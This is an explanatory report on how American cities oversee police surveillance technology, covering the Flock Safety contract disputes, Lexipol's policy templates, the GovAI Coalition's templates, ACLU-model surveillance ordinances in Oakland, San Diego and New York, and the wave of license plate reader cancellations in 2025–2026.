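Even a contract that anyone can read may get little scrutiny. In March 2026 Berkeley's city council was due to vote on a master contract with Flock Safety, whose license plate readers the city's police already used. The police wanted to add 16 fixed cameras, drones and feeds from private cameras whose owners volunteered them, all on Flock's platform. The city's Police Accountability Board, a civilian oversight body, received the contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where the board was to discuss it. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board went through the clauses and asked for nine amendments. The main ones show how much the contract would decide.

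| Question | Flock's proposed terms | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls changes to the platform? | Flock may make any upgrade it considers necessary to stay competitive | The city's written consent for changes that affect data access or sharing |
| What happens to the data afterward? | Flock keeps a permanent license to use anonymized data | The license ends with the contract, and Flock certifies that it has deleted the data |
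| What if another company buys Flock? | The contract passes to the buyer without the city's consent | The city's written consent first |
| When can the city leave? | If Flock commits a material breach and fails to fix it in 30 days, or becomes insolvent | At any time, on reasonable notice |
| What does a violation cost Flock? | At most the previous 12 months' fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program | A higher limit, and minimum penalties for unauthorized access or sharing |

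The clause on upgrades matters most for data sharing. California law bars police from giving plate data to agencies outside the state. In July 2025, a Berkeley police audit found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data through a statewide tool on Flock's platform, using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. In Mountain View, which has since ended its contract, the same kind of search was active on 29 of 30 cameras without the police department's knowledge, and more than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 searches. A use policy can forbid Berkeley's officers to share data, but a setting on the vendor's platform determines who can search it. In its letter, the board plausibly blamed the upgrade clause for what happened in Mountain View, but it did not quote that city's contract.

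The board also worried about relying on a single vendor. Once plate readers, cameras and drones all run on one platform, an outage or security failure affects all of them. Switching vendors would require new hardware, retraining and moving years of data, which would weaken the city's position in later disputes over price or privacy. The board advised the city to bargain before signing, when it has the most leverage.

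Berkeley's oversight board was critical of the contract and reviewed it in a hurry, but it acknowledged that a single platform has operational advantages and that the contract names the city as owner of its data. Limits on liability and clauses allowing a sale are also normal in business software. However, Berkeley's surveillance ordinance requires legally enforceable penalties for intentional violations, and the board thought that limiting liability to about one year's fees left that requirement with almost no force. If the board was right, a standard contract term would have weakened a law the city council passed, and few cities have an oversight board that would notice.

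### The company behind the police manual

Contracts bind the vendor and the city, but internal policies set the rules for employees, and in police departments a private company often writes those policies. Lexipol, founded in 2003 by a business executive and two former officers who had become lawyers, sells policy manuals by subscription. For *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (2018), Eagly and Schwartz, law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, requested records from the 200 largest police and sheriff's departments in California. They found that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states used the company, including as many as 95% of law enforcement agencies in California. In a later article, *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform*, they put its share of American law enforcement agencies at over a fifth.

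A Lexipol subscriber receives a draft manual for its state, with each policy marked as legally required, best practice or discretionary. It can adopt, change or reject each policy and accept later updates with a click. Lexipol markets the service mainly as protection against lawsuits. Eagly and Schwartz found that the company had resisted writing policies stricter than court decisions require, because stricter policies could increase a department's legal exposure. They could not learn much about who writes the policies or why. Executives described disagreements between the legal team and staff who worry about officers' safety, but the company appeared to keep no records of its decisions that a court could order it to produce.

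Lexipol now supplies AI policies in the same way. Lexipol (2026) advertised a webinar on generative AI, which produces text and images, as help in avoiding "a credibility crisis or a legal issue". Its template, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024), requires a department to appoint an AI coordinator with 13 duties, including regularly auditing each system and keeping a list of approved systems, which the department may publish "when appropriate". The template bars officers from using AI as the sole basis for analyzing the facts of a case. Lexipol recommends that departments consult a lawyer and their IT provider before changing the coordinator's duties. The template does not cover AI built into facial recognition.

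The police department in Bozeman, Montana, uses a version of Lexipol's template that carries the company's copyright notice, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026). Its statement of purpose and list of prohibited uses match the template almost word for word. It omits the section creating the AI coordinator, along with the audits and the list of systems, but still assigns the coordinator to train officers. Someone who read only Bozeman's policy would not know that the company had recommended audits. Bozeman also has rules that the template lacks. Officers must use department accounts so that the city can keep the records, and trainees may not use the software for their work.

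Other departments have similar text. The Milwaukee Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shares whole sentences with Lexipol's template, with small changes such as "laws, ordinances, and policies" for "law, rule, or policy". The St. Paul Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025) describes the technology's benefits in nearly the same terms. Neither match proves that the department copied from Lexipol, since all three could have drawn on a common source, but Lexipol's version is the oldest. A training bulletin from the El Segundo Police Department in California, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026), explicitly credits Lexipol, listing the rules under the heading "Lexipol policy statements".

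Eagly and Schwartz objected to a private company setting public rules without public input. They did not find that Lexipol's policies were worse than those departments write themselves, and they thought many subscribers probably had more complete and current manuals than they could have produced alone. Departments that write their own policies often do so without public input too. Friedman and Ponomarenko note in *Democratic Policing* that police departments' internal rules are rarely made public or debated.

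Public debate happens occasionally. In September 2025, the agenda papers for a committee of San Diego's police oversight commission included a rival text, the Future Policing Institute's *A Model Policy for the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An outside organization wrote that draft too, but residents could read it and comment at the meeting.

### Templates from other governments

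Cities also write templates for one another. San José started the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 with around 50 government agencies that shared worries about AI vendors and privacy. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). Its free documents include an AI policy, a plan for handling incidents, a FactSheet of questions for vendors and a Vendor Agreement that cities can attach to a contract. The coalition invites officials to "borrow, edit, and adopt" them, and the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026) recommends the coalition to cities drafting their own rules.

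The vendor documents address the weakness that Berkeley's board complained about. A single city has little power to make a vendor explain what data it trained a system on or agree to be audited. If hundreds of agencies send the same questions, answering them becomes a routine part of selling to government. Johnson and colleagues found that cities were already using the coalition's language, though most planned to take only the parts they considered important. They also found that the documents have no effect on software that a department buys below the spending threshold, or through another government's contract that nobody reopens.

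Unlike Lexipol, the coalition publishes its templates and the names of the agencies on its board, which include San José, San Antonio, St. Paul and Colorado's Department of Revenue. The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* reserves full participation for government staff, though academics and nonprofits can co-chair committees. The officials who write the templates are therefore often the ones who buy and run the software. They know how purchases go wrong, but they may care less than residents do about whether the city should buy a system at all.

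In April 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, partly so it could raise money from philanthropic donors. The identity of those donors will matter to anyone judging the templates later.

### How much the policies copy

Local governments commonly borrow language for their AI policies. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, studied the public AI policies of 21 cities and counties and found that they were largely built from the language of other governments and organizations, according to Route Fifty's *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025). No one seems to have used a computer to measure the shared wording in city AI policies, so how much of a typical policy is copied remains unknown.

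The closest measurement concerns schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares official guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming had copied a template from the nonprofit initiative TeachAI word for word, and Utah and West Virginia had adapted it. The researchers counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, but these overlap, so one copied passage of 100 words produces 91 of them. The total is about what 70 such passages would yield, in documents that run to 1,539 pages. Most states evidently wrote much of their own guidance. Among the documents that credited contributors, none named a parent and only five named students.

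### What a small city gets

For a town with a dozen police officers and one IT employee, the realistic alternative to a template is often no policy. Lexipol charges by the number of officers, so a small department can afford a manual that a team of lawyers keeps up to date. The Intercept (2020) reported that when New York's governor ordered local governments to draw up police reform plans with their communities, the mayor of Saranac Lake believed several other towns were considering Lexipol. GovAI's quick-start guide is written for a city that will hire nobody. Existing staff fill the roles, one person can hold several, and someone volunteers to become the "AI Expert". A piggyback contract spares a small purchasing office months of work. Such help may not reach the places that need it most, since Johnson and colleagues found that employees in smaller cities were less likely to know it existed.

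When no one votes on AI rules, choices that benefit some people and hurt others look like paperwork. Austin, Texas, made some of these choices in public when its council passed a resolution that restricts AI monitoring of city workers and requires notice and consultation before AI significantly changes their jobs. A union local representing about 5,000 city and county workers publicly supported it, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. A union can press for rules like these when an item is on a council agenda, but it has much less chance to do so when a department downloads a policy or accepts a vendor's terms.

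## Did advocacy groups' surveillance ordinances give cities control?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) runs the main organized effort to stop police from acquiring technology without a public vote. Its campaign, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), offers councils a model *surveillance ordinance*, a local law requiring public review, usually a council vote, before a city agency buys or uses surveillance technology. More than two dozen places have passed a version. These laws have given councils more information and a formal chance to refuse, but there are few recorded cases of a council using one to stop a technology.

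### From one county to 26 places

ACLU affiliates in California wrote a model ordinance and began a statewide campaign for it in 2014, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has worked on these laws across the country. In 2016 a coalition won the first ordinance, in Santa Clara County. The coalition included the EFF, the ACLU of Northern California, a Muslim civil rights group and the local group Oakland Privacy. Later that year the national ACLU launched CCOPS with allied organizations and began pressing for laws in eleven cities, according to law professor Vincent Southerland in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*.

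Fourteen localities had surveillance ordinances by September 2020. The number had grown to 26 by March 2026, about two more a year, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*. The pace seems to have picked up since then. Urbana, Illinois, began requiring council approval of new police technology in August 2026, and Anchorage adopted reporting and oversight rules in November. On December 7, Atlanta's council voted unanimously for public inventories, impact reports and regular audits, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance* (2026). The total is probably close to 30 now, depending on which laws count as versions of the advocacy groups' model.

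ACLU-style surveillance ordinances still cover only a small share of American cities. A police department is far more likely to work under Lexipol's policies than under one of these ordinances.

### What the ordinance requires

*Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), by San Diego's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, describes the steps in the city's 2022 ordinance. For example, if the police want gunshot sensors in two council districts, they must first hold at least one community meeting in each district. They must then write an impact report explaining how the sensors work, where they will go, what they cost and what the alternatives are. They must also write a use policy stating what the sensors are for, how long the city keeps the data and who may see it.

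A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews both documents at a public meeting and makes a recommendation, and then the council votes. To approve the sensors, the council must find that their benefits outweigh their costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights and liberties, and that no alternative that costs less money or affects civil liberties less would work as well. Because the rules cover use as well as purchase, they should also apply to free trials and donated systems.

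If the council approves, the police must file an annual report on how they used the sensors, whom they shared data with and what residents complained about. The board reviews the report and the council votes on it. As proposed in 2022, the ordinance also let a private party sue the city for violations. A successful plaintiff could recover legal fees and actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever was greater.

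The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill*, last updated in April 2021, gives the city council control over equipment that comes through federal programs. Many police departments first acquired surveillance technology through such programs. The bill comes with instructions for adding a ban on government face recognition or extending the same council review to military equipment.

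### Who does which part of the work

The ACLU's national office maintains the model text and the overall strategy, and state affiliates take the text to particular cities. The Wisconsin affiliate gives Milwaukee residents a prewritten message to send to their alderperson. The ACLU of Georgia presented the model to the Doraville council in September 2026, then organized a march on Atlanta's city hall in November. In Alexandria, Virginia, a council resolution followed an ACLU framework, and the city manager said the staff needed more time with it (Belmore 2026, *City Council to take up surveillance technology resolution Nov. 24*).

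Local groups supply speakers, volunteers and knowledge of the council. Chapters of Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against unconstitutional searches, worked on the laws in Cambridge, New York, Oakland, Palo Alto, Santa Clara County and Somerville, according to the group's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. A council member then has to introduce the text and get it through review by the city's lawyers.

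In San Diego, a coalition called TRUST SD drafted the ordinance, and the city attorney reported that most of it followed Oakland's. Councilmember Monica Montgomery Steppe sponsored it. According to the San Diego Reader, she and the coalition took advice from Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission and had co-authored five similar laws in California. The help from the coalition and Hofer was a legislative subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff described.

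City lawyers still changed the draft, which had required the city to identify the race of every person a surveillance technology captured. They replaced that requirement with an analysis of whether the technology affected some groups disproportionately. They also added protections for confidential security information at the request of the city's IT department.

### What the first 14 ordinances did

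In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, law professor Mailyn Fidler (2020) examined whether the 14 localities that had adopted surveillance ordinances by 2020 were using them. Seven showed active oversight and four showed none. Madison and New York had passed their laws too recently to judge, and she could not verify what Nashville had done. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, approving purchases or use policies, requiring revisions and completing annual reports. Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco had so far only produced reports.

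The four inactive places were Somerville, Lawrence, Palo Alto and Yellow Springs, a village in Ohio. They tended to be smaller than the active ones, and Fidler thought they might have bought little surveillance technology. If so, their inactivity doesn't show whether the ordinance works.

Fidler also compared the 14 ordinances with the ACLU's model. Ten covered equipment acquired through the federal government, and eight allowed some form of citizen lawsuit. She was surprised that so many included a right to sue, because council minutes showed it was among the most contested provisions. Only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Seattle and Berkeley allowed them but required the city to publish them. Advocates therefore did better at limiting the police and the federal government than at limiting the companies. Fidler does not show that vendors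 lobbied for this result, and councils may have feared that a ban would leave them unable to buy the technology.

*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021) added BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's regional rail system, and counted ten places with a right to sue. Palo Alto's law expressly barred such suits. The report comes from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against police surveillance and so had reason to favor these laws, but it also found that some places responded to the reporting requirements with boilerplate.

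Councils learned a good deal in cities that took the requirements seriously. Cambridge's second annual report covered more than 40 technologies, 26 of them used by the police, across 23 departments. Council members then asked how many gunshots reported by residents had been missed by the city's gunshot detection system, a question they might not have known to ask without the report.

Fidler's categories measure whether a city followed the procedure. A city that reviewed and approved every request would count as active, so her results can't show whether the laws reduced surveillance. Her study seems to be the broadest comparison so far, and the evidence since 2020 comes mostly from individual cities.

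### Oakland's commission and its lawsuits

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of the fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that the city council scaled back in 2014. Under the city's 2018 ordinance, the volunteer commission reviews each technology before the council votes. San Diego's coalition copied this arrangement. According to a coalition member cited by Gizmodo, Oakland and San Diego were for a time the only American cities whose surveillance ordinances included a civilian board.

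The commission's review of police drones is the best evidence that this process can change a decision. In February 2020, commissioners questioned a police report on drone flights because they thought some flights had violated the ordinance. They also sent the proposed use policy to a special committee because they worried about drones over large crowds. DeGroff and Cahn report that, after debate at three commission meetings, the council approved the policy in December 2020 but limited purchases to drones with the capabilities the policy allowed and barred the police from spending city money on them. At the same meeting, the council banned predictive policing and police use of biometric surveillance, such as face recognition.

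But the commission depends on the police for information. In September 2021 Hofer, who was still its chair, sued the city, the police department and the city attorney's office. He alleged they had not handed over documents he had asked for two years earlier, according to The Oaklandside (2021). He filed as an individual and as head of Secure Justice, a nonprofit, under the provision that lets anyone sue to enforce the ordinance. The suit also alleged that Oakland police had broken California's ban on sharing license plate data outside the state.

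In November 2025 Secure Justice sued Oakland again. According to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025), it alleged that police had misled the council by claiming that only one company could supply gunshot detection, and it asked the court to stop the city from using license plate readers. These are one side's allegations, but if the head of an oversight body has to sue for records, something is wrong with the oversight, whichever side is right about the law.

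In 2025 the commission also voted 4–2 against a policy that would let police add private camera feeds to the city's Flock system, which already included 292 license plate readers, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. The vote was only a recommendation to the council, which makes the decision.

Much of the commission's work is more routine. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June includes an annual report on video transmitters that officers had not used in the previous year. Reports can also be slow to arrive. Papers for the commission's November 2025 meeting included a police memo on how officers had used a crime database in 2024, so a council member reading it then would have seen information 10 to 22 months old.

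### San Diego's exemptions

San Diego's ordinance began with the city's 2016 agreement to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, which its sustainability department promoted as a way to study traffic and parking. More than a year later, the police realized they could use the footage, and in 2018 they began using it in investigations. Most residents didn't know. After protests, the city shut the cameras off in 2020, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group in the TRUST SD Coalition.

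The council first approved the coalition's ordinance in November 2020. City officials then discussed it with employees' unions, as state bargaining law requires, but made no changes. In June 2022, Police Chief David Nisleit told the council that he would pull officers off federal task forces unless it exempted them, because public review might expose operations or classified information, according to the Times of San Diego (2022). The council voted 5–4 for the exemption. Coalition member Geneviéve Jones-Wright called the amendment "an ambush", and almost everyone who spoke about it opposed it, as Voice of San Diego reported. The police also won a cap on the legal fees that a successful plaintiff could recover. The ordinance passed that August.

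Oakland's practice weakens the chief's argument. Its officers also serve on task forces with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and the police report on each one to the privacy commission every year. Commission minutes from 2025 describe a lieutenant redrafting the Secret Service report and talking with the officers involved about compliance with state and local law (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). Annual reporting is less demanding than approval of every device, but Oakland's use of it suggests that San Diego could have asked for less than a full exemption.

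San Diego's council narrowed its surveillance ordinance after passing it. The ordinance gave departments one year to get approval for all the surveillance technology they already used. When few had done so by the summer of 2023, the council extended the deadline by three years. In January 2024 it voted 6–2 to exempt police databases, fixed security cameras on city property and ordinary business software, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). One of the exempted databases was a regional police network that U.S. Customs and Border Protection can search. A late amendment also exempted software that analyzes data the council had already approved or exempted. This matters for AI because a new program can reveal far more from old footage than the council expected when it approved the cameras.

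The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board was most critical just before the votes of December 2025. In its November memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board advised the council to stop using license plate readers until the police made several changes. It considered both the police and the vendor, Flock, out of compliance with the ordinance. It wanted Flock to state in writing that the company had obeyed the city's use policy and had not shared data beyond what the police had reported, because the city had no practical way to check. No one at the city appeared to be reading Flock's security audits, and the latest one didn't cover privacy. In their report, the police credited plate readers with helping in 11 homicide cases but did not give the total number of homicides.

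On December 9, the council approved all 54 police technologies before it, 52 of them unanimously. The streetlight cameras passed by 6–2. The plate readers passed by 5–3, with one abstention, after hours of public comment that mostly opposed them, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). The board had wanted the council to suspend the plate readers, but its review still improved the rules for them somewhat. Police Chief Scott Wahl credited months of work with the board for wider audits, better public reports and tighter rules on data sharing. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert noted that federal agencies with a warrant would also need a California warrant, which she said went beyond state law.

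Eleven months later, on November 16, 2026, the council reversed itself and voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the plate reader program. The vote followed news that police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The council acted through the ordinance's annual review, which its president moved up from December, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report. Other cities have also canceled Flock contracts, so an ordinance is not the only way to end such a program. San Diego's ordinance gave the council a set time to reconsider and a public list of problems from its own advisers.

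### New York requires disclosure only

New York City's law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, requires the police department to publish a use policy and annual reports, but doesn't require anyone to approve its purchases. Fidler attributes this to the design of the city council, which she says could require the police to report their tools but could not impose further oversight. The police posted draft policies for public comment in early 2021 with no public meetings scheduled.

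New York's police acquired a robot dog called Digidog in August 2020, two months after the council passed the disclosure law. Southerland recounts that officers used it about half a dozen times, including at a public housing building, before a video of it on the street spread online and public anger forced the department to give it up. The disclosure law seems to have had little to do with that outcome. Residents would depend more on official disclosure to find out about databases and algorithms, which don't make striking videos.

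Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance* reports that the council passed a package of bills in April 2025 to strengthen the law. Most council members evidently thought the original requirements weren't enough.

### Banning face recognition instead

Some cities banned a technology outright instead of putting it through review. In 2019 San Francisco became the first to ban police face recognition, as part of a broader surveillance ordinance. DeGroff and Cahn counted 13 bans by early 2021, including a statewide ban in Massachusetts that the governor had already narrowed to allow searches with a warrant or in an emergency.

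Seven of the 13 bans had an exception for face recognition results from third parties. A detective in one of those cities can't run a suspect's photo through the software, but can often use a result that a federal agency or a store's security team sends unasked. As more stores and home cameras use face recognition, these bans could have less and less effect. Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, had no such exception and let people sue over violations.

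A ban needs much less administration than a review process because volunteers don't have to read annual reports on the banned software, but it covers only the technologies it lists. In New Orleans, a 2020 bill originally included approval and reporting requirements for surveillance technology in general. The council dropped them and passed bans on face recognition, predictive policing and cell-site simulators.

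A police chief can also impose a ban alone, and can lift it just as easily. Milwaukee's chief announced a moratorium on face recognition in February 2026, before the city had a surveillance ordinance, and the ACLU of Wisconsin urged him to follow through.

### Southerland's criticism

Southerland, who wants to abolish police surveillance, argues that these laws may do more to justify the technology than to limit it. The department completes a checklist, the advisory body comments and the council approves. Police can then answer complaints by saying that the public has already had its say. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, makes the same argument and rejects such laws altogether.

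Southerland compares surveillance ordinances with earlier attempts to control police and intelligence agencies. The secret federal court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance approved 99.97% of applications between 1979 and 2012. Congress limited wiretapping in 1968, but its use has since grown. A 2014 study of the 50 largest police departments found only six civilian complaint boards that could discipline officers, while the rest could only advise. Privacy boards have the same weakness. Southerland found little evidence that surveillance ordinances, apart from outright bans, had been central to stopping any technology.

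All 54 requests passed at San Diego's December 2025 meeting, which seems to support Southerland. But approval rates can mislead, because departments may revise or drop a weak proposal before the vote. San Diego's police tightened their plate reader rules during the review, and Oakland's council attached conditions to drones that the police had not asked for. Even Southerland concludes that advocates should keep using the laws, because they bring out information and give opponents a place to organize. San Diego's 2026 vote, which came after his article, is probably the best example of what he hoped for.

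Giving the boards a veto would answer his objection about power, but it would also let appointed volunteers overrule an elected council. A smaller change would require the council to respond in writing when it rejects a board's advice. In San Diego, this rule would have required council members to explain in 2025 why they were keeping a system that their advisers considered out of compliance.

### The objection about delay and cost

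Police and mayors complain that the approval process takes too long and covers too much. The first approval under San Diego's ordinance, for streetlight cameras and plate readers, took nearly eight months, according to the San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023). Mayor Todd Gloria's office pointed out that the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology included Google Maps and email newsletter software.

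The complaint that the ordinance covered too much was fair. Before it passed, departments had listed about 400 technologies that might need review. Approving all of them within a year would have meant more than 33 a month, each with its own reports and community meetings. Some entries were duplicates, but even half that number would have overwhelmed a volunteer board. The budget analyst had warned of this in June 2022 and suggested combining meetings and reports, and excusing tools such as Zoom from annual reporting. Those changes would have reduced the work without changing the rules for police databases. Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted against the 2024 amendments, accepted that some changes were common sense.

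The cost of running the ordinance looks modest next to the price of the technology. The city budgeted $162,000 for one manager to run the process, and the analyst thought the police and the city attorney's office might each need one or two more people at up to $150,000 each. If both hired two, the total would be about $762,000 a year for all the technologies the ordinance covered. The city's streetlight cameras and plate readers alone cost more than $3.5 million in one year, according to an EFF campaign page. The estimate leaves out the time officers spend writing reports, and it can't account for crimes that police might have solved during an eight-month wait.

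Some of the delay came from the city's own choices. The privacy board wrote in its 2025 memo that San Diego had no paid professional privacy staff, which left compliance to employees who might lack the training. The first guide to complying with the ordinance is dated March 2026, more than three years after the law passed.

### Whom the coalitions represented

TRUST SD includes civil rights and immigrant rights groups, privacy advocates, and technology experts such as Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Its members are unelected and don't claim to be a cross-section of the city, but they speak for people the council might otherwise not hear from, including immigrants who cannot vote and Muslim families who told the council about harassment after the September 11 attacks. Some of these people could lose far more from a data-sharing mistake than the average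 resident, so they have a strong reason to organize.

Few residents took part directly. About 90 people spoke at the June 2022 meeting, many of them in favor of the ordinance, according to KPBS (2022). A little over a dozen came to oppose the amendments in January 2024. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that more than 100 spoke in December 2025. San Diego has about 1.4 million people, so even the largest of these groups was less than one resident in 10,000. Turnout is a poor measure of opinion, though, because it doesn't show how many of the people who stayed home agreed with the speakers.

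Even fewer people shaped the texts of the ordinances. Hofer chaired Oakland's commission, helped write laws for other cities, advised San Diego and sued Oakland to enforce its ordinance. His experience made the later laws better informed, but residents of several cities live under rules that one specialist helped write. Each council had to vote for those rules, which is more public approval than most vendor contracts get.

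In San Diego, the coalition made much the same argument in 2022, 2025 and 2026. It lost the task force vote by one and the plate reader vote by two. It won in 2026, when far more people were angry about license plate readers and when two council members who had supported the readers, Raul Campillo and Stephen Whitburn, changed their minds.

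## What happened when license plate readers became a public issue?

When San Diego voted to end its license plate reader program in November 2026, more than 280 local governments had already dropped theirs since the start of 2025. Nearly all had been customers of one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta, and most had no surveillance ordinance to prompt them. Flock sold much the same product throughout, while attention to it rose steeply. Its contracts are therefore a rare test of Culpepper's claim that business loses power as the public pays more attention to an issue.

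### One town's cameras, everyone's database

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the software records the plate, make, model, color, and details such as dents and bumper stickers, and that police can search the records without a warrant. Departments that join Flock's national lookup can search one another's records, so an officer can follow a car across several states without calling anyone. Flock officials say about 7,000 law enforcement agencies use 120,000 of its cameras and other devices.

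Flock says each city has "sole authority" over sharing its license plate data, but Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that many officials found they had been sharing more than they knew. In August 2025 Flock admitted to a pilot program with U.S. Customs and Border Protection, although its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts. Flock says the program has ended. Its system logs which agency ran each search and what reason the officer gave. Researchers and journalists who read the logs found that some local officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason, and were apparently searching on behalf of federal agents. In Texas, sheriff's deputies had looked for the car of a woman who had an abortion.

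The Trump administration's immigration crackdown made those searches alarming, and residents could also see the cameras. DeFlock, a map that volunteers fill in, showed about 76,000 plate readers of all brands in February 2026. By August it showed more than 130,000, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Hannah Foust started a group in Carrollton, Texas, after a camera went up outside the recreation center where she votes. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told NPR that police hubs combining face recognition, drones and gunshot detectors raise far more red flags than plate readers alone. Those hubs have drawn almost no large protests, probably because people don't see them in their daily lives.

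### Four local decisions

Austin's council approved Flock's cameras in 2023, and the police began a pilot in March 2024. Days before the council was due to vote in June 2025 on continuing it indefinitely, city auditors reported that more than 20% of searches lacked proper documentation or justification, and that the contract allowed Flock to keep data longer than the council permitted, according to EFF. More than 30 community groups campaigned against renewal, and dozens of people came to City Hall on June 3 to oppose it. Council members Mike Siegel and Zo Qadri also opposed it, the Austin Monitor (2025) reported. City Manager T.C. Broadnax then withdrew the item, and the program lapsed at the end of the month without a vote. One organizer said that as late as that Monday, the campaign did not seem to have the votes to win.

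Police Chief Michael Canfield of Mountain View, California, designed the city's license plate reader pilot to rule out immigration enforcement and searches from other states. An audit then showed that outside agencies had been searching the data anyway. The city shut down all 30 cameras, and days later, in February 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. Mayor Emily Ramos presented the decision as ordinary contract enforcement, asking, "What vendor would we allow to violate state law"?

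One resident's public records request led Pflugerville, a city near Austin, to cancel its Flock camera deal. Sam Aly, who filed the request, learned that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1,597,918 times between February 16 and August 15, 2026. Pflugerville's own police had run 5,078 searches. The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and on August 25 the council voted unanimously to cancel the deal (Petrovich, 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*).

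The 1.6 million searches work out to about 19 a day for each outside agency, roughly what routine searches of the whole network would produce if they simply included Pflugerville's cameras. Most of the officers searching may have had no interest in Pflugerville, so the total probably sounds worse than it was. But city officials had assured residents that nationwide sharing was off, and the log showed that it was on.

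In the college town of Oxford, Ohio, the police review commission recommended a compromise that would keep Flock but cut access from 2,215 departments to those in the surrounding counties. Councilmember Bill Snavely proposed ending the contract instead, because residents did not trust the neighboring departments either, and in August 2026 the council voted 6–1 to do so, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest*. Jason Bracken, who voted no, shared his colleagues' worries but thought the likely harm from misused data was smaller than the harm from losing a tool against crime.

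Other compromises failed in much the same way. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, limited data sharing to two local agencies and kept data for 14 days instead of 30, but the council still ended the contract. Tempe shut its system down although it had found no misuse, according to *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026). Officials and vendors bargain over safeguards like these when the public isn't paying attention. The safeguards persuaded few of the residents who turned up, many of whom doubted that a city could check whether outsiders were obeying them.

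Dunwoody, Georgia, by contrast, renewed its contract after the council delayed approval twice and negotiated more safeguards. Mayor Lynn Deutsch cited shoplifting that had closed stores and eliminated hundreds of jobs, so supporters there could also point to a visible loss.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts for 2026 range from about 23 to 165 for roughly the same months. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) gives the low figure, which includes only city councils that had voted. The high figure comes from Hofer's group, Secure Justice, and appeared in TechSpot (2026). DeFlock's count and the ACLU's, which Curl cites in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026), fall between them. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing over plate readers in two cities,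 has the longest list.

| Who counted | Total | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | About 23 | 2026, apparently before August | City council votes to cancel, reject, deactivate or not renew |
| ACLU, in Curl | More than 55 | Year to mid-July 2026 | Localities that ended Flock contracts |
| DeFlock, in NPR | About 100 | Up to August 2026 | Cities that canceled, rejected deals or deactivated cameras |
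| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 165 | January to late August 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals by cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions |
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Cancellations and nonrenewals with any plate reader company, leaving out pauses and changes of vendor |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. Secure Justice recorded 90 cancellations in August, about four times July's number, so a count from July was out of date within weeks. The Examiner's figure still looks low, because the institute lists more than 30 votes by city and town governments between January and July.

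The other reason is that councils made only some of the decisions. Of the 30 places the institute lists for October 2026, an elected body made the decision by vote in 14. A sheriff, police chief or mayor decided in ten, and it is unclear from the entries who decided in the other six. A police chief who can sign up for cameras without a vote can usually also drop them without one.

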